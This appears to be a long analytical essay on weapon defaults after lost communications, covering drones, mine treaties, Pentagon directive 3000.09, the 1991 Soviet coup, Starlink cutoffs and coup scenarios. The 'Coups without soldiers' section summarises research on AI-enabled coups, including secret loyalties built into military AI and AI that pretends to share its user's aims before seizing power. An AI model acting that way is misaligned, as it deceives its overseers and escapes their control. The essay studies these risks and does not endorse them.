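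Defenders of target lock can fairly point out that an artillery shell can't be called back either and, unlike a locked drone, can't follow a truck that turns off the road. Even with a perfect link, a pilot would need a moment to notice a child beside the target and steer away, so some of the last 5 seconds would be lost anyway. These arguments are strongest when the operator locks on late in the flight to an object they can see clearly.

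Jammers with a longer reach may make that kind of lock less common, because they force the operator to mark the target from further away. This lengthens the part of the flight that nobody can stop. If Mex's drone flew at 100 km/h, a lock made 2.5 kilometres from the target would come 90 seconds before impact, and q would be 0.975 on the once-an-hour assumption.

The claim that a person chose the target may weaken too. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes to let one operator control many systems by having each operator make fewer decisions. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics expects operations to be "practically autonomous", though not fully, within a year. An operator who approves software's suggestions for ten drones at once has formally chosen ten targets, but with much less time to look at each.

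## Rules on what a weapon must do when control is lost

No treaty deals specifically with a drone that loses contact with its operator, but for more than a century governments have written rules for weapons that nobody can call back, beginning with sea mines. A mine has no link to the crew that laid it once they have sailed away, so everything it does afterwards is its default behaviour.

### Drifting mines, moored mines and torpedoes

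Mines were so common in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 that governments wanted international rules to protect neutral trade, according to a background note in lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines* (1907). They adopted the convention on 18 October 1907. It covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them and cannot tell a warship from a ferry. Article 1, in the official text that the US State Department reproduces, forbids mines and torpedoes that do not become harmless in these conditions:

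| Weapon | Sign that control has gone | When it must be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting mine | The person who laid it no longer controls it | Within an hour |
| Moored mine | It breaks loose from its mooring | As soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | It misses its target | Once it has missed |

These are all fail-safe defaults. The rule for drifting mines works like a drone's lost-link timer. A fleeing ship can drop mines in front of its pursuers, but the mines should be harmless an hour later. In a current of two knots, a mine would drift up to two nautical miles while still live. A moored mine doesn't need a timer, because the break in its cable can trigger its disarming mechanism.

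A mine that stays on its mooring may remain live long after the crew that laid it has left. Article 3 requires warring states only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

The convention has never strictly applied in any war, which makes it hard to judge how well navies observed it, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College. Under Article 7, the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined the convention. Navies whose mines did not meet the standard had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also does not cover influence mines, which a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure can trigger without contact. The Naval War College article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced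 customary law, the rules that states come to accept as binding through their practice.

### Ten live mines in 10,000

Governments agreed much more exact rules for landmines in 1996. The rules are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 106 parties to the amended protocol.

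Aircraft and artillery can scatter mines over ground that their own soldiers never enter, so nobody is there to watch or fence them. Such mines must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation mechanism, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office. For anti-personnel mines of this type, the protocol's technical annex requires designers to ensure that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

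If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 to remain live after 120. If 1,000 remain and none of them blows itself up late, the back-up must disable at least 990, or 99%.

The back-up can be more reliable than the self-destruct mechanism because it depends on a vital part, such as a battery, running out. A flat battery may stop a mine from destroying itself, but it also stops the mine from exploding when someone steps on it. The 990 dead mines would still lie among the 10 live ones, and a farmer who found one could not tell whether it was live.

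Both percentages are design limits, but the 10% limit is far easier to test. If 29 mines all destroy themselves in time, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 remain live after 120 days, the maker would have to test about 3,000 mines and find none live.

Even then, the result would describe mines on a test range, and mines that land in mud or snow or have spent years in storage may behave differently. Measuring the failure rate in war would require counts of both the mines that failed and the mines the army scattered. Clearance teams can supply only the first count, and only for the mines they find.

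The protocol is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines. They need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no percentage. An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without a self-destruct mechanism if it fences and marks the minefield, has soldiers monitor it and clears it before leaving. But if an enemy drives the soldiers away and the army can no longer carry out those duties, the protocol excuses it from them, and the mines stay live with nobody watching them.

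### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

Neither of these mine agreements covers armed drones. The United States wrote a rule for that case in November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The directive binds only the Defense Department, including the armed forces. Paul Scharre, the analyst who later compared the runaway Shadow to a lost soldier, led the group that drafted it.

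The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was part of an unmanned platform, designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" it would not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Under this rule, a drone that lost its link did not have to return home or disarm itself. It could have a fail-safe default or a continuation default, as long as it did not choose new targets. The same limit applied when communications were degraded but not lost.

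A design that broke the rule could still go ahead if two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, any of those officials could ask to waive the review, but not the legal check.

### What changed in 2023

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) the first major update of the policy. The update omits the earlier sentence on lost communications, but its new definitions have much of the same effect.

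The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to select its own targets. A drone that searches for targets when it loses its link to the pilot has such a mode, even if the pilot controls it until then. The department would have to treat it as an autonomous weapon, so senior officials would have to approve it twice.

The 2012 rule was stricter about accidents. If a software fault made a drone attack the wrong vehicle whenever its video dropped out, its designers would have broken that rule, which governed what the weapon did after losing contact. The 2023 definitions depend on what the weapon is meant to do, so the drone would still count as semi-autonomous and the fault would fall under a general duty to minimise failures. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new text keeps the earlier list of possible causes of failure,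 which includes jamming and degraded communications.

The 2023 text is tighter in one respect. Both versions require a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander and operator intended, and the newer one adds the intended area and other limits. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator, which means a drone without a link must end the attack.

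This is the closest the 2023 text comes to a lost-communications rule, but its effect depends on how widely the commander sets the limits. A drone assigned to attack one truck within the next minute has very little freedom. One sent to search for targets across a district for three hours could lose contact at the start and still stay within its limits.

### Weapons outside the directive

The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons. It therefore doesn't cover an American Shadow drone that carries only cameras, even if the drone's return procedure fails. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided and wire-guided weapons. A simple attack drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact might fit that exclusion, but the directive would more clearly apply if the maker added target lock.

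The 2023 text exempts some autonomous defensive weapons from senior review. An operator must supervise them, they must defend a base or vehicle against a sudden or overwhelming attack, and they may fire only at equipment, not people. The 2012 exemption covered staffed bases and crewed vehicles. The 2023 exemption also covers the defence of unmanned vehicles and lets a networked weapon protect a base from another location.

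If that network fails, the operator can no longer stop the weapon. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and it includes degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. Read literally, this requires a second way to reach the weapon, or an automatic stop if nobody can reach it. But the directive does not state what the weapon must do when it loses contact with its supervisor. A designer could argue that a defensive gun should keep firing, because an enemy is most likely to cut the network just before its missiles arrive.

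### Three drones that lose contact

Suppose three armed American drones lose their links to their operators. One flies home, another completes its attack on a truck its operator had marked, and the third finds and attacks a different truck.

| After losing contact, the drone | Under the 2012 text | Under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with its weapons | Complies | Complies |
| Attacks the marked truck | Complies within the intended time | Complies within the intended time and area |
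| Finds and attacks another truck | Breaks the rule for semi-autonomous weapons, so needs senior approval | Counts as an autonomous weapon, so needs senior approval |

The directive is about attacks on the wrong target. The returning drone attacks nothing, so it complies even if it crashes on the way, provided its designers and testers did their work properly.

The directive expressly counts terminal guidance as a semi-autonomous function if the operator keeps control over which target to attack. That supports classifying the drone with a marked target as semi-autonomous, but the case is weaker if its software might switch to a similar truck nearby. The directive also counts homing weapons that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended target is in view. This is harder to ensure on a long flight without a link, because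 other vehicles may drive into view.

Under the directive, an operator can select a target by choosing a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a general class or a model of tank does not count. The third drone's crew therefore did not select a target when they ordered it to attack "any enemy truck". By the same definition, a Russian Molniya sent to attack whatever fuel tank it finds would be an autonomous weapon, although its crew chose the district and the type of object.

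Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive bans a drone that searches for new targets after losing its link. Both make it an exception that a senior official has to defend. Officials could approve it if they were satisfied with its testing, its legal review and the room it leaves for human judgment.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, the president gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. Unless a new version has replaced it, the 2023 text still applies.

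Two months before that order, the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document. The document says that a person starts each action in current systems, and it foresees others in which artificial intelligence starts the action and a person monitors it. It also says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

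The change would matter a great deal when a link breaks. If a person must start each attack, a broken link prevents new attacks even without a written rule. But if software starts attacks and a person can only object, they continue after the link breaks because the person can no longer stop them. This second kind of system needs an explicit default, and the department removed that requirement from its directive in 2023.

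CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. If that software runs on a distant server, a drone could still be linked to the server after the server has lost contact with every human. A rule based only on whether the drone has a signal would not cover this case. The case is easy to overlook under the present definitions, because readers can easily assume that the drone is the weapon and that its link leads to an operator.

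### The talks in Geneva

The CCW has also hosted more than ten years of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described the November 2026 meeting in Geneva as a chance for states to discuss what could become the basis of an international instrument. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted formal negotiations on a binding treaty.

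The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November without a binding agreement. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian, blames Russia for the failure to agree on more. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press), which relays Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents and puts the number of supporters at around 100. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

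Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

The conference agreed on no rule for a weapon that loses contact, and draft wording is not binding until states adopt it. A later instrument might deal with the problem indirectly if it followed the ICRC's proposals, which would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A drone that searches for new targets after losing its link could fall under the ban if its makers cannot predict what it will attack.

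An instrument limited to weapons that select their own targets might not cover a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has marked, which is the more common case in Ukraine. It could also miss a drone that a pilot flies for most of its mission but that searches for targets once the link breaks. To cover the second kind of drone, the experts would have to define an autonomous weapon by everything it can do, including after it loses contact, as the American directive did in 2023.

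They could also borrow from the mine protocol, which was negotiated under the same convention. A rule might require an armed drone to become unable to attack a new target within a set number of seconds after losing contact, and allow no more than one drone in 1,000 to fail. Showing compliance would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as with the mines. But unlike a mine's mechanism, which stays the same after it leaves the factory, a drone's software may change every few weeks, and each change could require new trials.

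### An enemy who jams the link

The main objection to such rules is that an enemy can exploit them. If drones must stand down when they lose contact, jamming is a cheap way to stop them, and an enemy can learn from a published rule that this will work. A country that obeys the rule could lose to one that does not. The Defense Department shares part of this concern. Its 2023 directive specifies that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets".

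The objection is strong against a duty to stand down, but much weaker against a ban on choosing new targets. Suppose a force launches 100 drones at an enemy with jammers, and every drone allowed to attack finds something to hit. Twenty keep their links throughout, 30 lose them after the operator has marked a target, and 50 lose them before that.

| Rule after losing contact | Attacks that go ahead | Attacks on objects that no person chose |
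|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 20 | 0 |
| Finish a marked attack but choose nothing new | 50 | 0 |
| Search for new targets | 100 | 50 |

Jamming stops 80 attacks under the strictest rule and 50 under the narrower one. Once the operator has marked a target, the enemy gains nothing by jamming the link. If the software picks the wrong object one time in ten, letting the other 50 drones search would produce 45 correct attacks and 5 wrong ones. Whether that result is acceptable depends on what is nearby.

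Under the narrower rule, the force still loses 50 attacks in this example. It could recover some of them by marking fixed targets before launch, as Ukraine did when it assigned each Spiderweb pilot a particular aircraft, or by guiding drones through a cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The force might also want its drones to attack the jammer. The operator could choose a particular jammer in advance, but under the American definitions, a drone told to attack any jammer it meets would be choosing its own target.

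An enemy can also exploit the opposite default. If a drone searches for fuel tanks after losing its link, the enemy can set out decoys to waste its warhead, or jam it over a town where the only fuel tank belongs to a petrol station.

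## What the default does to a controller's power

An enemy may jam a controller's link to his force, but plotters may also break it to isolate their own president, and a company that owns a satellite network may cut it because it objects to an attack. A controller wants to be sure that nobody else can use his force and that nobody can stop him from using it. He can have both assurances while he is in contact, but once he is cut off he usually loses one of them, and the default determines which.

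Peter Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, distinguishes two ways of controlling nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, leaders use locks, codes and rules to keep subordinates from using the weapons on their own. Under delegative control, subordinates have the means or the authority to act, and leaders rely on their judgment.

American missile crews are under assertive control because they need a code from outside to launch. A British submarine commander has everything he needs to launch on board, so he is under delegative control even if the letter in his safe forbids him to fire. Perimeter was under assertive control until leaders switched it on, but if they then lost contact with it, they could no longer control it.

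### Who gains from silence

With a fail-safe default, a controller can disarm a force by sending no orders. If mutineers seize a missile base, its weapons will not work without the controller's order, so he does not have to find, fight or persuade them.

But under a fail-safe default, anyone else who can silence the controller can also disarm the force. Worn-out equipment can have the same effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes how, in the late 1990s, Russia's deteriorating central command system periodically slipped into a neutral state in which it could not send orders.

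Assertive control also makes the transmitter worth capturing, because a force that obeys only one transmitter will obey whoever holds it and its codes. Blair's *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* reports that the Russian General Staff could launch land-based missiles by remote control from war rooms near Moscow and elsewhere, bypassing the crews in the field. Requiring headquarters to take part in a launch guards against a rogue officer, but crews have no chance to refuse rogue generals who can launch without them.

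A fail-deadly default protects a ruler against a decapitation strike but gives him no way to call off the attack if he is alive but out of contact. Anyone who can imitate the trigger can also set off the attack. Pre-delegation lets a person check whether the ruler is dead, but that person may refuse to retaliate or may prefer to take the ruler's place.

| Default | What an isolated controller keeps | Who else gains |
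|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Assurance that nobody can use the force without the sender | Anyone who can cut the link |
| Continuation | The attacks he has already ordered | Whoever gave the last order before the break |
| Fail-deadly | The threat of retaliation | Anyone who can imitate the trigger |
| Pre-delegation | The hope that subordinates will do as he would wish | The subordinates |

### Gorbachev's dead telephones

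In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. General Staff officers had travelled with him to look after his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal through which he could authorise a strike. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the officers' later testimony to prosecutors.

At 16:32 on 18 August, their equipment showed that every line was dead. They could still reach a local exchange by radio telephone, and the operator there blamed "a breakdown", but after 17:00 nobody answered. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior duty officer that the lines were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's communications, so it had been able to cut the lines without capturing anything.

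In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, whose division of the General Staff ran the briefcase system, learned of the break soon after 17:00. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev doubted this explanation because he had already heard about the coup on the radio. That afternoon, on orders from the General Staff, the duty officers left Foros and flew to Moscow with the terminal, its memory erased. The Moscow Times' *WHOSE NUCLEAR BUTTON?* reports that Gorbachev did not regain his nuclear communications until he returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

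Witnesses and analysts disagree about who could have launched Soviet missiles in the meantime.

| Source | Claim about the three days |
|---|---|
| Boldyrev | Disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system |
| Igor Maleshenko, a Gorbachev aide | The country had no ability to retaliate |
| Yuri Maslyukov, head of the Military-Industrial Commission | The General Staff could retaliate without the president |
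| General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff | He had changed the codes and was in complete control |
| Blair | The power to launch lay with Moiseyev and Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov |

Boldyrev's behaviour is evidence against his claim. According to The Moscow Times, he asked someone to look into the fault and went home as usual, which is hard to believe of an officer who thought the country had just lost its nuclear deterrent. Maleshenko, whom the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted that September, worked for Gorbachev, whom the plotters had isolated. Moiseyev also had an interest in his version, because some reports had named him as a supporter of the coup. Tsypkin still counts him as one, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) said in a correction that nobody had established this, and Gorbachev denied it.

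The Moscow Times distinguishes the "authorizing" codes in the briefcase, with which a leader gave permission to launch, from the separate "enabling" codes held by the military, which made the missiles work. Cutting off Gorbachev removed his ability to authorise a strike, but the military still had the enabling codes. The General Staff therefore probably could have launched without permission.

The commanders did not give that power to the plotters. Tsypkin, drawing on Blair's research, reports that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases, which Yazov and Moiseyev held. There is no evidence that Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the plotters' figurehead, received one. Officers could see that Yanaev might not stay in power, and that Gorbachev or the Russian leader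 Boris Yeltsin might soon ask what they had done.

The commanders' choices therefore mattered more than the technical controls. Locks prevented one faction from simply taking over the arsenal, but the people who could have worked the locks still had to refuse to do so. Deference to authority also helped the plotters, because the briefcase officers and their superiors let the KGB shut them off with little protest.

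Perimeter would not have helped Gorbachev, because it monitored the General Staff's line and not the president's. A system that monitored his line, and could launch without detecting nuclear explosions, could have attacked the United States because the KGB had cut his telephone line.

On 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons, and the answer did not reassure him, according to the National Security Archive (2021). Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. By 2004, Tsypkin writes, services that reported directly to the president controlled his bodyguards, telephone lines and bunkers. This made it harder for a security chief to isolate the president, but it did not take the codes away from the generals.

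### Musk's decisions in 2022

The KGB was part of the Soviet state, but Starlink, which Ukraine depends on, belongs to SpaceX, an American company run by Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk made two decisions about Starlink's coverage, and early accounts of one of them were wrong.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk mistakenly said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian sea drones approaching the Russian fleet had "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly" as a result. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on as far as Sevastopol. Snopes (2023) quotes Isaacson's first correction, in which he accepted that the Ukrainians only thought they had coverage. Fortune (2023) reported that Isaacson added the next day that he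 had also been wrong to think Musk first decided on the policy on the night of the attempted drone attack.

According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began, but Musk says nobody had ever activated it. In both versions, the drones had no coverage when they needed it and Musk declined to provide it.

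Musk gave two reasons. He did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war, and he said American sanctions barred the service in Crimea without government permission. Snopes asked the Treasury to confirm the second point and had received no reply when it published. Musk also said he would have obeyed an order from President Joe Biden to provide coverage, but that none came.

The other decision concerned the Kherson region, where Ukraine was retaking territory in late September 2022. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage there. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints the Reuters account, which rests on three people familiar with the command. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary in *Reuters*. Surveillance drones lost contact, and artillery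 units struggled because they used Starlink to aim. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* adds that the order covered an area near Beryslav where Ukrainian troops were trying to surround Russian forces.

SpaceX disputed the report, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Many outlets carried the story, but all relied on Reuters and its unnamed sources. Even so, the claim is more serious than the corrected one about Crimea, because Musk is said to have removed a link that troops around Kherson were already using, whereas in Crimea he declined to extend one for a new attack.

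Neither decision required Musk to command soldiers. Drones and guns that needed his network became less useful when he withheld it. This gave him a veto over some Ukrainian operations, but he could not use it to order an attack. A network's owner also has less influence if a drone can finish its attack without the link, which gives an army that rents its communications another reason to buy terminal guidance.

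### The whitelist of February 2026

Russian troops had been using Starlink too, through terminals that middlemen bought and registered abroad. By late 2025 they were mounting terminals on drones, which let pilots steer the drones by live video to targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. On 27 January 2026 a drone that was reportedly controlled this way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* reports that SpaceX then blocked signals to terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, and that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, later announced a "whitelist", under which only terminals that Ukraine had verified would work in the country.

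The whitelist reversed the network's default. Previously, a terminal worked unless someone found a reason to block it, but now it worked only if the ministry had approved it. Ukraine could disable a stolen or smuggled terminal by leaving it off the list, without knowing where it was.

SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Fedorov, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Ukrainian officers at the front reported smaller effects. One deputy battalion commander said assaults had slowed, while the chief of staff of the Azov Corps saw no noticeable change (Kyiv Independent, *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*).

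The number of Russian attacks only weakly supports the claim of a collapse. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. The drop also began three days before the main cut-off.

Reports of how much ground Ukraine recaptured vary just as widely. The Insider gives one estimate of more than 200 square kilometres in under a week and a more cautious one of 49. In *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, Adams quotes a Ukrainian army spokesman who denied that there had been a major counter-offensive. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, which could explain some of the gains.

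The effect on long-range drones is clearer. Rubikon, the Russian drone centre, had regularly published videos of strikes deep behind the front but posted none after the start of February. A Ukrainian analyst told Adams that Russian operators could no longer steer drones on to chosen targets 100 to 250 kilometres away. Troops could fall back on radios and field telephones, but a pilot cannot fly a drone that far with either. Russian officials denied any effect, and one said that only a few units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy.

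Russia began to adapt within days. By 9 February it was sending its own satellite terminals to the front in large numbers and linking drones through a mesh network, in which each radio relays signals for the others, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026). The replacement dishes were bulky, slow and easy to spot. Some Russian soldiers tried to regain Starlink access by paying Ukrainians to register their terminals. Ukrainian volunteers set up a fake registration service and collected the details of 2,425 terminals. Artillery and drones then hit many of those near the front. A force that has lost its link may reveal its position while trying to restore it.

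Ukraine learned from the Starshield disruption of October 2026 that its access depended on others. SpaceX had imposed a restriction without notice, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that it acted at the White House's request. If so, this veto differed from the one in 2022, when Musk said he had heard nothing from the president. A government can use a private owner to restrain an ally, and the ally may not know whether to persuade the government or the owner. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said Ukraine sought American approval to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

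### Coups without soldiers

The plotters of 1991 depended on commanders who could refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what would happen if machines replaced such commanders and their troops. Their paper is about future AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today's drones are far from having these abilities.

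Someone could use military AI to seize power in at least four ways. A flawed command structure might make the machines obey one person even when the orders are illegal. A developer might build in a secret loyalty that the armed forces fail to detect. An attacker might hack the machines. Or someone might use AI to build a private force quickly and in secret.

A small group of soldiers can carry out a coup if the rest of the armed forces stay out of the way. Davidson and colleagues cite coups in which 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and only 10 carried out a takeover in Ghana in 1981. Plotters can therefore gain almost as much by disabling loyal machines as by capturing them, and according to the paper, hacking could do either.

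If every loyal drone stands down when it loses contact, plotters with a few hundred drones and a good jammer may face no opposition. Shared software worsens the problem because one flaw could affect most of the force. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

The paper would also have autonomous weapons refuse some orders that a military leader insists are legal. That would restore something like the service chiefs' refusal in 1991, but it is hard to do well. The paper concedes that people may not trust machines with such judgments, and that AI systems may have less context than humans and be easier to fool. A drone that has lost contact has even less context, and might refuse a lawful president's orders because plotters have told it that he resigned.

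The threat also looks less immediate if people still do the physical work. Someone has to arm, fuel and launch a present-day drone, and that person can refuse. This protection weakens as armed forces automate their bases, but a leader who replaces those people then has to trust the machines. Davidson and colleagues concede that a coup using AI that only pretends to share its user's aims might succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself.

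### A capital out of contact for six hours

Suppose a country has 1,000 armed drones spread evenly over ten bases. At midnight 700 are parked, 200 are circling without a target, and 100 are flying to targets the government chose in a border war. Plotters cut the capital's link to the drones and seize two of the bases. The government restores contact at 06:00. The drones accept orders only from the capital, unless the default changes that.

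Under a **return** default, the 300 drones in the air fly home. The plotters end up with 200 drones at their two bases but cannot use them without the capital's codes. The government cannot use any of its 1,000 drones either, so the crews at the other eight bases cannot intervene. If six hours are enough to arrest the cabinet, the plotters win without flying a drone. Otherwise, the government gets 800 undamaged drones back at 06:00.

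The plotters would do better to capture the government's transmitter than to silence it. They could use its codes to command all 1,000 drones, including those at loyal bases, unless the crews there disabled theirs by hand.

**Continuation.** The 100 drones with targets attack them, and nobody can call them off. The other 900 return or stay where they are. The plotters gain more if they hold the transmitter for ten minutes before cutting the link. They could order the 200 circling drones to attack loyal barracks, and once the link was cut, the government could not cancel those attacks.

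**Attack.** All the drones launch against a list of foreign targets that the government drew up in advance. Nobody can stop the 300 already in the air. The plotters could disable the 140 parked at their bases, and loyal crews could disable the other 560 if they were willing to disobey. By morning the country may be in a war that neither side in the coup wanted.

Plotters who knew about this default would avoid cutting the link. They might capture the president but keep the signals going, in which case the default would protect the link but not the president. If the default required an explosion as well as lost contact, as Perimeter did, plotters could cut the link without triggering it, so it would not deter them.

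**Transfer to a second controller.** After 30 minutes of silence, authority passes to a general in another city. If he is loyal, he can command 860 drones (300 in the air and 560 parked at loyal bases) for five and a half hours, which may be enough to defeat the coup. If he has joined the plotters, they can take control of all 1,000 drones by cutting one cable, so a careful plotter would recruit him first.

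| Default | Who can direct the drones | Who can stop them | What the plotters can seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Nobody | Nobody needs to | 200, unusable without the codes |
| Continuation | Nobody, but 100 attacks go ahead | Nobody | 180, unusable without the codes |
| Attack | Nobody | Crews, for the 700 on the ground | 140, if they disable them in time |
| Transfer, loyal general | The general, for 860 | The general | 140 |
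| Transfer, disloyal general | The plotters | The plotters | All 1,000 |

Transfer also creates a problem at 06:00, when the capital's signal returns. A loyal general hands the drones back, but a disloyal one can claim that the plotters have captured the capital and that the signal is false. The drones cannot detect whether the general or the capital is lying. A rule that the capital always takes precedence would give control to whoever held its transmitter, whether that was the government or the plotters.

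A government that fears its own generals more than a foreign attack has good reason to choose return, while one that expects a foreign enemy to destroy its capital has a better case for transfer. Many governments have reason to fear both, and they may not know during the first hour whether they face a coup or a foreign attack.

### Renewal orders from several offices

Dividing the controller's authority makes capture harder. Suppose armed drones stand down unless they regularly receive a renewal order, and the president, the defence minister and the speaker of parliament share the power to send it. Plotters would then have to capture several offices to keep the drones in use.

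The drawbacks depend on how many offices must agree. Suppose there are three offices, and each is available and willing 95% of the time, takes ten minutes on average to respond, and has a 10% chance of coming under plotters' control during a coup. Suppose also that all of these are independent, that the offices get the request at the same time, and that their response times are exponentially distributed.

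| Approvals needed | Renewals that fail | Chance that plotters can send one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office, which acts alone | 5% | 10% | 10 minutes |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 27% | 3 minutes |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 8 minutes |
| All three | 14% | 0.1% | 18 minutes |

Requiring two of three offices to agree improves on a single office in every column. Requiring all three leaves the plotters almost no chance, but it disarms the force by accident about one time in seven and lets any one office disarm the country by refusing. An average wait of 18 minutes would be acceptable for a routine renewal but not for a decision to launch under attack, for which the Soviet timetable gave leaders only about ten minutes.

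The interval between renewals also matters. With daily renewals, the two-of-three rule would make the force stand down by mistake about once every 138 days. But daily renewals would probably not affect a six-hour coup, because the drones would still be operating under the previous renewal. To disarm mutineers within an hour, the offices would have to renew every hour, and the force would then stand down by mistake about once every six days.

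Allowing one missed renewal before the drones stand down would make accidental stand-downs rarer. If misses were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in two years. Mutineers would control the force for at most two hours. But real outages often last longer than an hour, so one fault could easily cause both misses.

Deadlock is harder to deal with than delay. If the president and parliament are quarrelling over a war, one side may withhold its approval to bargain. With a fail-safe default, their quarrel leaves the country undefended, and an enemy who hears of it may attack. A fail-deadly default would be worse, because the quarrel could set off the weapons. Requiring renewal by several offices therefore makes sense only for a force that stands down when renewals stop.

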